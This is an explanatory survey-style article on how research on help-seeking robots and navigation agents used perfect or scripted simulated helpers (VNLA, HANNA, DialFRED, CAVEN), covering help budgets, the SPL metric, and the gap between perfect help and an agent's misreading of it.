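# Perfect and scripted helpers in research on robots that ask for help

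## What it means for a robot to ask for help, and why researchers used perfect helpers

A robot that asks for help can stop partway through a task, send a request to a person and use the reply to carry on. It may need directions, the identity of an object, or someone to take the controls for a while. Engineers want this ability because robots get stuck where people would not. A robot exploring a tunnel may meet debris that it cannot plan a route around, or a household robot may search the wrong floor. A little information from a person can rescue the task, but asking takes up that person's attention, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask.

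The helper is whoever or whatever answers the robot's request. In most of the research, the helper has been a program that looks up its answers in the simulator's data, such as the full map of the building, the target's position, and the shortest path to it. This data is called privileged information because the robot has no access to it. A simulated helper is called an oracle if it answers from privileged information and the experiment treats its answers as correct.

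Earlier robotics research started from the person instead. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) described collaborative control, a way of driving a robot remotely in which the robot asks its operator questions and treats the operator as a limited resource. They watched eight volunteers use a handheld computer to steer a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. A small indicator on the computer blinked whenever the robot had a question. The questions helped the volunteers, especially novices. But the volunteers also overlooked questions, put them off and grew tired of them, and one compared the repeated queries to spam. The researchers concluded, "ask a question too often and the human will stop collaborating".

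### One request, step by step

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) introduced HANNA, a simulated world built around tasks like finding a mug in a house the robot has never entered. The robot acts, asks for help, gets an answer and interprets it, a loop common to the whole field.

The robot (called an "agent" when it exists only in software) starts in a bedroom. It has one camera and a fixed number of time steps, but no map and no reading of its own position. At each step, a learned rule called the ask policy computes the probability of asking for help from the current view, the task and a record of past actions. If the agent does not ask, a separate navigation policy either moves it to a neighbouring spot or stops it.

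The agent sets off and gets lost in a bathroom, where the ask policy triggers a request. In HANNA, the agent can ask for help only near one of the simulated assistants around the house, each of which covers certain routes. The assistant's program selects the available route that passes closest to a mug. It replies with a written instruction that leads through a bedroom to the coffee table in the living room, and a picture of the view from the place where the agent should leave the route.

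The agent then has to interpret the help. It pauses its search for the mug and treats the instruction as a subtask. It has to connect the words "carpet" and "coffee table" with what the camera shows, and compare each new view with the picture. When a view matches the picture, the agent leaves the route, receives another picture of a spot near a mug, and returns to the original task. It gets lost again, asks again, follows another route into the kitchen and stops beside a mug. Stopping during the main task ends the attempt, even if the agent is in the wrong place, whereas stopping during a subtask ends only the subtask.

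An agent can fail even with a flawless helper, for example by taking the wrong door after a correct instruction. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) called this interpretation error, the gap between what the helper meant and what the agent did.

### Vision-and-language navigation and its simulators

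HANNA belongs to vision-and-language navigation, the study of agents that follow instructions in ordinary language to move through places they see only by camera. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's tasks by how much the agent may communicate. In the simplest tasks, the agent receives one instruction at the start and nothing more. In guidance tasks it can only signal that it needs help, and in dialogue tasks it can ask a question in words. The standard test, Room-to-Room (R2R), dates from 2018 and is one of the simplest tasks. An early agent completed about 20% of the test's tasks in buildings it had not seen in training. By July 2026 the best methods passed 85% in simulation, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

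Three simulators recur in this research. Matterport3D consists of 10,800 panoramic views photographed inside 90 real buildings, and the simulator built on it links viewpoints less than five metres apart into a graph. An agent jumps from one viewpoint to the next, without motors or collisions. AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, has synthetic rooms that look less real but contain objects an agent can handle. Its first version had 120 single-room scenes of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Meta's Habitat lets an agent move continuously through scanned and synthetic interiors, typically in short steps and small turns.

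All three must store the building's layout and the agent's exact position to draw each view and score the result, so adding an oracle takes almost no extra work. On a Matterport3D graph, for example, finding the shortest path to the mug is a routine calculation.

The same calculation supplies the training. In imitation learning, a teacher program works out the right action at each step from the simulator's data, and the agent adjusts its policy to make that action more probable. Over one run the usual training loss is

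$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^{*} \mid o_{\le t}, I)$$

where $a_t^{*}$ is the teacher's action at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $I$ is the instruction and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The loss shrinks as the agent gives the teacher's choices higher probability. The teacher disappears once training ends, whereas the helper remains for the test. In simulation, though, both often rely on the same shortest path.

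### Measuring success and measuring help

Success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes, which in R2R means stopping within three metres of the goal. The agent has to declare that it has finished. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, insisted on this so that an agent could not earn credit by wandering past the target. They also proposed the field's main measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

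$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $S_i$ is 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 if it does not, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the nearest mug is 12 metres away and the robot travels 20 metres to reach it, it scores 0.6 on that task. An agent that always succeeds but takes paths twice as long as necessary scores 0.5 overall, and so does an agent that fails half the time and takes the shortest path the rest of the time.

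SPL counts only distance. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists as a known fault that robots can turn on the spot without lowering their score, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that they can also pause. A robot that spends ten minutes in the bathroom waiting for an answer still scores 0.6 for finding its mug. This hardly matters when the helper is a program that replies at once, but when the helper is a person, the score leaves out a real delay.

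Studies of asking therefore need a separate measure, the help rate, which has two versions that are easy to confuse. The per-step rate is the number of requests divided by the number of steps, so a robot that makes two requests in 40 steps has a rate of 5%. The per-task rate is the share of tasks in which the robot asks at least once, so a robot that asks twice on every task has a rate of 100%.

An oracle also distorts the trade-off between success and requests. If every answer is right and requests carry no penalty, more asking can only raise the success rate, and the best policy is to ask all the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore imposed a help budget, a fixed limit on requests in each task, so that the ask policy has to decide where to use them.

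### The kinds of stand-in helper

Simulated helpers differ in the information they hold and in the form of their answers.

| Helper | What it knows | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Route reader | The map, the agent's position and the shortest path to the target | The next few moves or a stretch of route, in words and sometimes pictures |
| Question answerer | The simulator's records of objects, such as where the target is and what it looks like | A fact, in reply to a particular question |
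| Expert who takes over | A good next action from wherever the robot is | The actions themselves: it controls the robot for a time |
| Chooser among offered options | Which of the robot's proposed actions is the right one | One item from the robot's list |

How much the agent has to interpret depends on the form of the answer. When a person gives directions, the agent has to match them to rooms and furniture. When an expert takes over, the agent has nothing to interpret, because the expert's actions are carried out exactly as intended. The agent also has very little to interpret when a person chooses from a list, which is part of the appeal of KnowNo, a method that uses a statistical test to decide when a robot should offer a person options.

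Language models have made these types harder to tell apart. In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a guide model the agent's position, the target's location, the map and the shortest path, and had it answer the agent's questions in ordinary sentences about landmarks and directions. The agent doesn't see the coordinates, but the guide is still an oracle. The simulated user in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) is somewhat more like a person, because its prompt calls for "natural information blind spots" so that it doesn't have every fact.

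### What an oracle takes for granted

Researchers who use a perfect helper assume that the helper is correct, that it is available, and that it and the robot understand each other. Fong and colleagues had already seen all three assumptions fail in 2003.

Researchers often assumed correct help as a deliberate simplification. Nguyen and colleagues gave their advisor perfect knowledge "for simplicity", and noted that a useful advisor needs only some advantage over the agent. Researchers continued to make similar assumptions. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, point to an earlier method that assumed human input was always beneficial, and to others that did not account for help working better in some situations than in others. With human helpers, it can be hard to say what a correct answer is. When the laboratory robot stopped because of a simulated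 rise in temperature and asked for a new safety level, no simulator could supply the right value. One volunteer raised the limit slightly, and another set it very high, "so I won't be bothered again".

Help is harder to get in HANNA than in most setups, because the agent must first come within range of an assistant. It then receives an answer in the same time step. Jiang and colleagues' simulated users also reply immediately, which the researchers list as a limitation. In the 2003 study, some questions expired before the volunteers noticed them, and some volunteers delayed answering while they steered through a tight space.

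A robot and its helper have to understand each other, but simulations have tended to remove the robot's task of making its request clear. With a route reader, the agent only sends a signal, and the helper takes the agent's position from the simulator, so it cannot misunderstand the request. Real requests can be unclear. The laboratory robot would ask "Can I drive through?" and attach a camera image, and a volunteer complained that he could not tell what it proposed to drive through. Sheng and colleagues have the agent and the guide exchange sentences, but in their main experiments both are separate sessions of one model, GPT-6 Astra, which probably makes misunderstandings rarer than they would be between a robot and a stranger.

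### The case for oracles

Researchers had good reasons to accept all this, the first being the time it would take people to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained their agent on ten million examples, in 100,000 batches of 100, in about 17 hours on a single graphics card. If each example had involved one request, and a person had taken ten seconds to answer it, the answers alone would have taken more than three years without a break. Even Jiang and colleagues, who started with recordings of 27 real operators, fitted simulated users to those recordings and used them to enlarge the training data.

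A program also gives the same answer to the same request next year, in another laboratory. Anderson and colleagues, a working group formed to bring order to navigation research, backed simulation mainly because it makes experiments reproducible, which is seldom possible with physical robots. They quoted the old joke that "simulations are doomed to succeed" and agreed that the scepticism was deserved, as it still is. When Wang and colleagues tested navigation methods on a physical robot in ten real scenes, one method that had succeeded in 61% of simulated tasks succeeded in 22% of the real ones, although a differently built system reached 51%. Those trials tested seeing and moving, not asking, but they are a reason not to treat any simulated success rate as a forecast of real performance. A comparison between two ask policies inside one simulator is more reliable, because both are tested in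 the same houses with the same helper.

Oracles are most useful for comparing when agents ask for help. If the helper never errs or delays, and two agents share a navigation policy and a help budget, any difference between their success rates comes from when they asked. Imperfect simulated helpers still give much of this control. Jiang and colleagues tested seven alert policies with simulated novices and experts. With 20 human participants and a real robot, they compared their learned policy, a simple threshold rule and no alerts. The human trials confirmed the main result. Participants explored an average of 678 square metres with the learned policy and 596 with the threshold rule, and they received fewer alerts with the learned policy. Recovery time was harder to interpret. In simulation, where replies were instant, it depended almost entirely on the quality of the intervention, and with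 novice-like users it fell from about 101 seconds to 41. With people it also depended on how quickly they reacted, and the drop from 14 seconds to 11 was not statistically significant.

Finally, an oracle shows roughly how much an agent can gain from asking. On 100 R2R tasks, the agent that Sheng and colleagues built succeeded 86 times without help and 100 times with it, and its SPL rose from 63.7% to 82.2%. Correct and immediate answers therefore added 14 successes, and no human helper could have added more on those tasks. If the success rate had stayed at 86%, the problem would have been in the agent, which was either asking at the wrong moments or misusing the answers. This limit applies only to help in the form of information. On a physical robot, the same system can also ask for physical help, such as having a person open a closed door.

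## Helpers that read out the shortest path

The simplest oracle plans a route to the target and puts the next part of it into words. Nguyen and colleagues built one for a task they called Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance (VNLA). Someone gives the agent a goal, such as "find a towel in the kitchen", but no directions. The agent searches the building using a camera and, when it gets lost, signals an advisor, who replies with a short instruction. In the experiments, a program generated the goals from 289 object names and 26 room names. Another program acted as the advisor and took its directions from a route planner that had the full map and the location of every object, according to Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*.

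### From a route to an instruction

A VNLA agent can turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt its camera up or down by 30 degrees, go forward to a neighbouring viewpoint, or stop. When it asks for help, the advisor reads the agent's position and heading from the simulator and gets the next four actions from the planner. The advisor has a fixed phrase for each action and merges repeated turns, so right, right, forward and left becomes "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". It puts this in front of the original goal, and the agent works from the combined text.

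In VNLA, the agent's navigation network runs twice at each step. The first run gives every action a tentative probability. The ask policy, a separate network, uses those probabilities, the camera image and the number of requests left to decide whether to ask. The second run chooses the action, using the new instruction if there is one. This design combines action probabilities and a separately trained model, which Gu and colleagues list as two ways for an agent to decide when to ask.

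Nguyen and colleagues called their training method Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention, or I3L. Besides the usual teacher, it has an advisor who helps during both training and testing. Direct intervention means taking control of the agent, as when a driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car, while indirect intervention means giving the agent an instruction, which it may misread.

The teacher and the advisor can contradict each other. If the instruction is "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right, the teacher plans a new route from the new position, and the rest of the instruction may now be wrong. An agent that always copied the teacher in such cases could learn to ignore instructions. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by letting the teacher steer for the four steps after each request during training, so the agent never strayed from an instruction. The agent therefore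 got no practice in recovering from a misreading, even though it had to carry out the instructions by itself in the test.

### Five rules for when to ask

The ask policy needed a teacher too. Calculating the best moments to ask would have taken a lot of computation, because they depend on the agent's internal state and on a navigation policy that keeps changing during training. The researchers instead wrote five rules, and the teacher requests help when any one of them applies.

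| Rule | The agent should ask when... | Needs privileged information? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | it is more than 8 metres from the shortest path | Yes |
| (b) | it is "confused", with its probability spread over several actions | No |
| (c) | it has stayed at one viewpoint for nine steps | No |
| (d) | it has at least as many requests left as steps | No |
| (e) | it is at a goal, but its most probable action is to go forward | Yes |

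Rule (b) uses entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The agent counts as confused when its entropy is within 1.0 of the maximum. With natural logarithms, the maximum for six actions is about 1.79, so the rule applies above 0.79. An even split between two actions gives 0.69, so an agent slightly less certain than that counts as confused.

The teacher can check rules (a) and (e) during training because it has the map and the target's position. In the test, the agent has to guess from its camera whether they apply, and it did this very badly. With only those two rules, it succeeded in 5.6% to 8.8% of tasks in unseen buildings, depending on the distance set in rule (a), compared with 6.4% for an agent that never asked. With only rules (b), (c) and (d), which it could compute itself, it succeeded in 35.5%, slightly more than with all five.

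Nguyen and colleagues blamed the small number of buildings. They also pointed out that by the end of training the agent had memorised its examples and rarely went wrong, so it saw few situations in which it should ask. Whatever the cause, the map was useful for answering requests but contributed almost nothing to their timing. That is encouraging for physical robots, which can also notice that they are unsure or stuck without a map.

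### Setting the help budget

Each task came with a limited number of requests:

$$B = \frac{T\tau}{k}$$

The agent may take $T$ steps and has a help budget of $B$ requests. Each answer contains $k$ actions, and the answers together may cover a share $\tau$ of the steps. The researchers set $k$ to 4 and $\tau$ to 0.4, so the budget is a tenth of the number of steps. In a task with 20 steps, the agent can make two requests, and the answers can cover eight steps.

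The formula often gives a fraction, which the program randomly rounds up or down. The maximum of 25 steps gives a budget of 2.5 requests, so the program allows two requests half the time and three the other half. With 13 steps, it allows one request 70% of the time and two 30% of the time. This rounding keeps the average share of assisted steps at 40%, which makes it fair to compare advisors who give longer or shorter answers. An advisor who described only two actions at a time could be asked four times in a 20-step task.

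During training, $T$ is the number of actions on the planned route. Using the same number in the test would reveal how far away the target was, so the researchers instead took the average number of actions between the two types of room in the training data, say from a hallway to a kitchen, and added a small margin. If the kitchen is unusually far from the hallway, the agent can run out of steps without making a mistake. This tight limit probably lowered every success rate in the study.

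### How much the help was worth

Nguyen and colleagues compared the learned ask policy with simpler ways of using the budget. The table gives success rates, where success means stopping within two metres of a goal.

| When the agent asked | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At the start, until its requests ran out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
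| When the learned policy chose | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the five rules said so | 52.3% | 35.0% |

Help mattered most in unseen buildings, where even badly timed requests tripled the success rate. Better timing raised the rate by 9.4 percentage points over random requests, and the learned policy performed very similarly to the rules it had copied.

The policy that asked at the start did worst of those that asked for help. One likely reason is that the answers it received overlapped. An agent that asks at its first and second steps receives two sets of four actions, which together cover only five steps instead of eight. The learned policy also made more than half of its requests in the first fifth of the run, so asking early was not a mistake in itself.

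The researchers trained a separate agent with each ask policy, so the agents may have differed in how well they navigated. Some of the 9.4 points could come from better navigation rather than better timing.

### Almost nothing lost in transmission

To find out how much the agent lost by misreading instructions, Nguyen and colleagues trained another version that could not misinterpret them. When this agent asked for help, the advisor gave it the same instruction but also overrode its actions. It succeeded in 34.6% of tasks in unseen buildings, compared with 34.5% for the agent that had to follow the instructions by itself.

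The instructions helped somewhat even when the advisor was steering the agent. When the advisor took over without giving an instruction, the success rate was 32.2%. The researchers attribute the benefit to the extra information the text gives the agent.

The agent understood its advisor very well, which isn't surprising because the advisor had one phrase for each of the agent's six actions. Following an instruction was closer to decoding than to understanding directions. VNLA was a good test of when to ask for help, but it could show very little about whether a robot would understand a person's answer.

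The VNLA simulator also gives the agent some less obvious help through its "forward" action. If the next viewpoint on the shortest path is within 30 degrees of the centre of the agent's view, the action takes the agent there. Otherwise, it takes the agent to the viewpoint nearest the centre. For example, if one doorway is slightly to the left and another is slightly to the right, an agent that goes forward passes through whichever one leads to the target, without having to choose.

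Nguyen and colleagues defined the action this way so that their teacher would never suggest a move that left the shortest path. Every agent in the study benefited, including the one that never asked for help, so the comparisons between them still hold. But the absolute success rates are probably higher than they would have been with an ordinary forward action. The definition also made the advisor's job easier, because the simulator picked the right doorway. A robot told by a person to "go forward" might pick the wrong one.

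The researchers assumed in a footnote that the advisor has perfect knowledge of "the environment, the agent, and the task". To give a useful instruction like "turn 60 degrees right", the advisor must know exactly where the agent is and which way it is facing. A person helping from another room would have to work that out first.

Microsoft adds that in real use the person who gives the task would generally also be the advisor. This fits poorly with VNLA's assumption that the person setting the task may not know how to do it. One of Microsoft's examples is a robot that helps its owner find a misplaced phone. The owner could direct the robot to the bedroom, but couldn't read out the shortest path to the phone without knowing where it was.

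### HANNA's assistants know only some of the routes

Nguyen and Daumé later described the language in earlier simulations, including VNLA, as "primitive, highly scripted". They tried to make the helper more like a person in HANNA, their simulation of assistants scattered around a house.

A VNLA advisor is always present. A HANNA assistant notices the agent only within a "zone of attention" that extends two metres around it, and the agent may get lost in a part of the building with no assistant. Nguyen and Daumé set no fixed help budget, but the zones and a limit of 50 steps restrict the agent.

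The assistants also know less, since each one knows only the routes that start from its own location. A building has 211 routes on average, connecting about 125 locations, and the agent may need to follow several routes, one after another, to reach its target.

Nguyen and Daumé took the instructions from the Room-to-Room dataset, for which crowdworkers had written 21,567 descriptions of routes through Matterport3D buildings. Writing new instructions for every possible journey would have been a huge job, because a building with 125 locations has 15,500 ordered pairs of start and finish. Nguyen and Daumé proved that about 1,740 well-chosen instructions would be enough to connect every pair, provided the agent could follow a chain of instructions without error. In practice, they found that the existing routes were enough for the tasks they set.

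When the agent asks, the assistant chooses a route by this rule:

$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{r \in R}\ \min_{v \in r,\ g \in G} d(v, g)$$

Here $R$ is the set of routes the assistant knows, $v$ is any location on a route, $G$ is the set of goal locations, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between two locations. Suppose the agent is looking for a mug and the assistant knows two routes. One passes within three metres of a mug and then continues down a hallway. The other ends seven metres from a mug. The assistant chooses the first and sends a picture of the route's closest point to the mug, where the agent should leave the route. Nguyen and Daumé guarantee that an agent that follows the help correctly will end up closer to a goal than it was when it asked.

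That guarantee depends on more knowledge than the assistant is supposed to have, because the distances in the formula come from the full map. An assistant can describe only a few routes, but it can always identify which of them passes closest to a mug, even if none of them enters the mug's room. A person who knew only those routes would often have to guess.

The simulator helps in two other ways. As soon as the agent asks for help, the simulator moves it to the start of the chosen route and points its camera in the right direction, so the agent never has to work out where the directions begin. When the agent leaves the route, the simulator also gives it a picture of a goal, which a helper who knew only the route would not have.

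### The cost of misunderstanding

HANNA has two sets of results. In the main text, the success rate in unseen buildings was 8.1% without help, 47.5% with it, and 83.6% with what Nguyen and Daumé called perfect assistance interpretation. But the software had processed the tasks in batches, and whenever one agent switched to a new subtask, the software also reset part of the memory of every other agent in the batch, so an agent's result depended partly on which other tasks ran alongside it. Nguyen and Daumé repeated the tests one task at a time and recommended that other researchers use the new figures.

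| Unseen buildings | Main text | Repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Help, with the agent's own interpretation | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| Help, with perfect interpretation | 83.6% | 79.0% |

The change is small and does not affect the conclusions. The success rates quoted below come from the repeated tests.

In the perfect-interpretation test, the assistant gave the same kind of help, but the researchers let the teacher control the agent during each subtask so that the agent could not misunderstand the help. The teacher moved the agent along the shortest path to the place in the assistant's picture, then returned control. The agent still decided when to ask for help and where to go between subtasks.

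This raised the success rate by 33.6 points. Perfect help, carried out perfectly by the agent, would have added about 71 points over no help, and the agent gained just over half of that. In VNLA, letting the advisor take over made a difference of about a tenth of a point. The tests differ because VNLA used a newly trained agent, while Nguyen and Daumé changed only who was in control during the test. Even so, the gap between the results is so large that replacing six stock phrases with human directions is probably the main reason for it.

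"Interpretation" here covers more than language. An agent can understand every word and still fail to recognise the coffee table or miss the place where it should leave the route. Unfamiliar surroundings seem to have been a large part of the problem, since the agent had little trouble with new directions in buildings it had seen but often failed to follow them in buildings it hadn't. In seen buildings, perfect interpretation raised the success rate only from 86.7% to 90.2%, even though the agent had never received those instructions there before.

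Another test fits this explanation. When the assistants sent pictures without written instructions, success fell by 2.4 points in seen buildings but by 15.5 points in unseen ones. An agent that has memorised a building can find a place from a picture of it, but in a new building it needs the written instructions.

HANNA also confirmed that the timing of requests matters. In unseen buildings, the learned ask policy reached 45.4% with 4.4 requests per task. Asking at random reached 36.0% with 6.6 requests, and asking after every five steps reached 33.6% with 7.1.

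The agent's teacher had an advantage that no person could have. After each run, it marked the points beyond which the agent never got any closer to its target, and treated these as the moments when the agent should have asked for help. In unseen buildings, the learned policy was right about 77% of the time when it judged that the agent was lost, but it recognised fewer than half of the cases in which the agent really was lost.

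### What stayed perfect

HANNA made the helper harder to reach, less knowledgeable and more natural in its language, but no less reliable. Its assistants never give a wrong direction or keep the agent waiting. They also answer every request, even though Nguyen and Daumé justified their work partly by pointing out that people "may be unwilling to help too frequently".

A program can answer the same request any number of times, but people tire of repetition, as Fong and colleagues' volunteers did. About 11% of the learned policy's requests came from places it had already visited during the same task. Without the part of the training that discouraged repeated mistakes, the figure was 40%.

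The crowdworkers had written their descriptions for someone who would walk the whole route, not in answer to a lost robot. HANNA reused the descriptions for an agent that might leave the route halfway. The agent could not say what it had already tried or ask which carpet the instruction meant. CVDN, a collection of conversations between pairs of people navigating a building, has much more natural exchanges, but it offers no help once an agent leaves the recorded paths.

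### Route readers in 2026

Researchers still use the shortest path as a source of help, though it now tends to be less obvious. In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier work, including VNLA, for helpers that return the best action or a paraphrased piece of the route. They also objected to counting all requests equally. "Is this the right laptop?" and "Which way should I go?" each use one request under a fixed budget, but the answer to the second reveals far more.

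Their alternative is to give each type of question a price. A question about the route costs 0.240, one about the target's appearance 0.182, one about its room 0.162, and a request for confirmation 0.103. The score for a successful task is

$$e^{-\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the price of the $i$-th question. A failed task scores zero. An agent that succeeds after two route questions scores 0.62, and one that succeeds after two confirmations scores 0.81.

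This removes the need for a fixed budget in the score, but the prices reflect how much information an answer gives the robot, not the burden on the person answering. Zhao and colleagues calculated them by having a language model rate how useful different clues were in 18,385 human-written navigation records. A confirmation has a low price because it reveals little, yet the person still has to stop and look at the camera image.

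The route helper is a more elaborate version of the VNLA advisor. It takes a video clip of the first four metres of the shortest path, combines it with information from the map, and produces a hint about rooms and landmarks. The agent never receives coordinates or exact actions. It asked for a route outright in only 10% of its questions in the route category, and asked where the target's room was in 65%.

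Zhao and colleagues also found that a perfect helper does not make extra questions useful. When they let an existing navigation agent called GTA ask freely, it asked 8.3 questions per task and completed 26.7% of tasks. When they penalized and limited its questions, it asked 3.4 per task and completed 26.0%. An agent may be unable to use an answer even when the answer is correct.

The guide used by Sheng and colleagues, which has the shortest path but answers in ordinary sentences, has the opposite problem. Their agents used its answers so well that their success rates became almost equal. Without help, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash succeeded in 55% of Room-to-Room tasks, 31 points behind the GPT-6 Astra agent. With help, it reached 98%, only two points behind. The DeepSeek agent needed about twice as many questions, 3.2 per task against 1.7, so the number of questions now distinguishes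 the two models better than the success rate does.

Sheng and colleagues then tested which answers had mattered. The guide still gave directions, but each run ended the first time the agent asked whether it had arrived. The success rate of the GPT-6 Astra agent fell from 100% to 90%, only four points above its result without any help. Directions still made its paths more efficient, but most of the 14 extra successes depended on the guide confirming or correcting the agent's belief that it had reached the goal. VNLA's advisor could do the same, because "stop" was one of its phrases, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed. The effect was larger in HM3D-OVON, a test where the agent has to find a named type of object and stop within 25 centimetres of an accepted viewpoint. The same change cut the success rate there from 100% to 69%.

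## Helpers that answer questions from the simulator's records

A route reader needs only a signal from the agent, but a program that answers questions such as "Where is the knife?" has to interpret the question, find the fact and put it into words. Researchers first simplified this by fixing the questions and answers in advance. Later they used language models for more of the work. These models can handle unplanned questions but can also get the facts wrong.

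### Answers from templates

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) has one of the simplest oracles for answering questions. Its tasks are short household jobs in AI2-THOR, such as slicing a tomato or putting a plate in the fridge. The instructions leave out details the agent may need, such as which knife to pick up when there are two on the table, so the agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn. The oracle answers by filling in a template for each type of question.

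| Question | Where the oracle gets the facts | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | The object's position relative to the agent, and the surface or container that holds it | "The fork is behind you on the countertop." |
| What does it look like? | The material in the simulator's records, and a colour name worked out from the object's pixels | "The knife is silver and made of metal." |
| Which way should I turn? | The agent's starting point and the place where the correct sequence of actions ends | "You should turn right." |

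An accurate answer may not help the agent. If both knives are silver, the example in the table describes either one. The answer about turning compares only a start and a finish, so it leaves out any need to go around the counter first. The oracle also cannot answer questions about objects that are irrelevant to the task. In training, the agent earns 1 point for finishing, and loses 0.05 for asking a question and 0.1 for asking one that the oracle cannot answer.

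Even so, these answers nearly doubled the agent's success rate in rooms it had not seen in training.

| What the agent asked | Success rate, unseen rooms | Questions per job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% | 0 |
| A random type of question | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| Every valid question, at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| What the learned ask policy chose, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| What the learned ask policy chose, at any time | 33.6% | 0.71 |

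Gao and colleagues' agent did slightly better with a few well-chosen answers than with all the answers it could get. When they let it ask after every step and lowered the penalties, it asked 21.4 questions per job, and its success rate rose only to 34.7%.

They also tried an oracle that ignored half of the questions of one type. Performance fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the agent with the learned ask policy, and by 2.2 to 2.4 points for an agent that asked at random. When answers about location were often missing, the learned policy asked 28% fewer questions about location and 81% more about direction. Missing answers are easier to learn from than wrong ones because the agent can tell when an answer is missing.

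DialFRED also includes 53,000 questions and answers written by people. Each crowdworker watched a ten-second video of the room, chose a question that might help, watched an expert do the job, and then answered the question. Two workers who saw the same job agreed on what to ask only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The workers' answers contained 7,915 different words. The oracle described a floor lamp as "to your front right", while a worker wrote that it was "in the corner of the room by the window".

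The ask policy learned from the workers' choice of questions, but all the success rates above were measured with the oracle's answers. Gao and colleagues reported none for agents that received the human answers, and they noted that templates may be easier for an agent to understand. HANNA's agent did much worse when it had to interpret human directions, so this agent's success rate would probably have been lower than 33.6% with the workers' wording.

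### An agent that asks about its own plan

A DialFRED agent asks for a fact it lacks. In *CAVEN* (Liu, Paul and colleagues, 2023), the agent instead makes a guess and asks whether it is right. The paper's example is a child looking for a hidden toy. A parent could say "look inside the wooden trunk", but the child may not know what a trunk is. If the child asks about "the large brown box" instead, the parent can answer yes or no.

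The CAVEN agent has to find an object that is making a sound somewhere in a building, and the sound may stop before the agent arrives. An exchange with the oracle works like this:

1. The agent forecasts its next four moves.
2. A second network turns the forecast into a question in ordinary language.
3. A network on the oracle's side reads the question and converts it into one of 12 directions, spaced 30 degrees apart.
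4. If that direction is within 30 degrees of the true shortest route, the oracle says yes. Otherwise it says no and describes the next four steps.

The agent can also request an instruction instead of asking a question, which is useful when it sees no landmark to ask about. In tests, it tended to ask questions when it was moderately confident about where the sound was coming from, and to request instructions when its confidence was low.

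A yes takes the helper less effort than an instruction, and Liu and colleagues built this into the penalties. The size of the penalty for the $k$-th instruction is

$$\zeta(k) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k\,(0.6 - e^{-\nu})}{\nu} & \text{if } k < K \\[2ex] 0.6 - e^{-k} & \text{if } k \ge K \end{cases}$$

where $\nu$ is the number of steps an instruction covers and $K$ is the budget. With four steps and a budget of two, the first instruction costs about 0.15, the second 0.46 and the third 0.55, and no later one costs more than 0.6. There is a further charge for asking again too soon. For comparison, the agent gains 1 for moving towards the goal and 10 for stopping near it. Direct requests and wrong questions share a total budget, which is three in the main text of *CAVEN* and two in its appendix.

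The agent is not penalized for a correct question, one that gets a yes, unless it asks too soon. The success rate with unfamiliar sounds was 42.0% under this rule, compared with 32.1% when correct questions were penalized as much as wrong ones. The researchers think the rule gave the agent a reason to get better at predicting its path.

The table compares CAVEN with two earlier systems, SAVi and AVLEN, in buildings new to all three. SAVi gets no help, and AVLEN can only make a fixed request for an instruction.

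| System | Sounds heard in training | New sounds |
|---|---|---|
| SAVi | 33.9% | 24.8% |
| AVLEN | 36.1% | 26.2% |
| CAVEN | 48.4% | 42.0% |
| CAVEN with a noisy oracle | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| CAVEN with an oracle that supplies the correct actions | 54.8% | 49.7% |

The last row shows that interpretation error lowered the agent's score by six to eight points. Another test separated the value of a yes or no from that of the instruction that follows a no. An agent that could ask questions but received no instructions succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with new sounds, not much more than SAVi achieved without help. When an instruction followed each no, the success rate was 36.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of conversation therefore came from being given directions along the shortest path.

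In the noise test, Liu and colleagues gave each answer a 25% chance of being wrong. Wrong answers either swapped yes and no or described a random path. CAVEN's success rate fell by three to four points and stayed above AVLEN's, which the researchers took as a sign that CAVEN is robust.

The test was fairly gentle, though. Going by the reported figures, the agent had about two and a half exchanges with the oracle in each task, so it met a wrong answer less than once per task on average. A false no probably does little harm, because the instruction that follows it is usually correct. The errors were also random, whereas a person who has the wrong room in mind would give the same bad advice each time, so asking again would not help.

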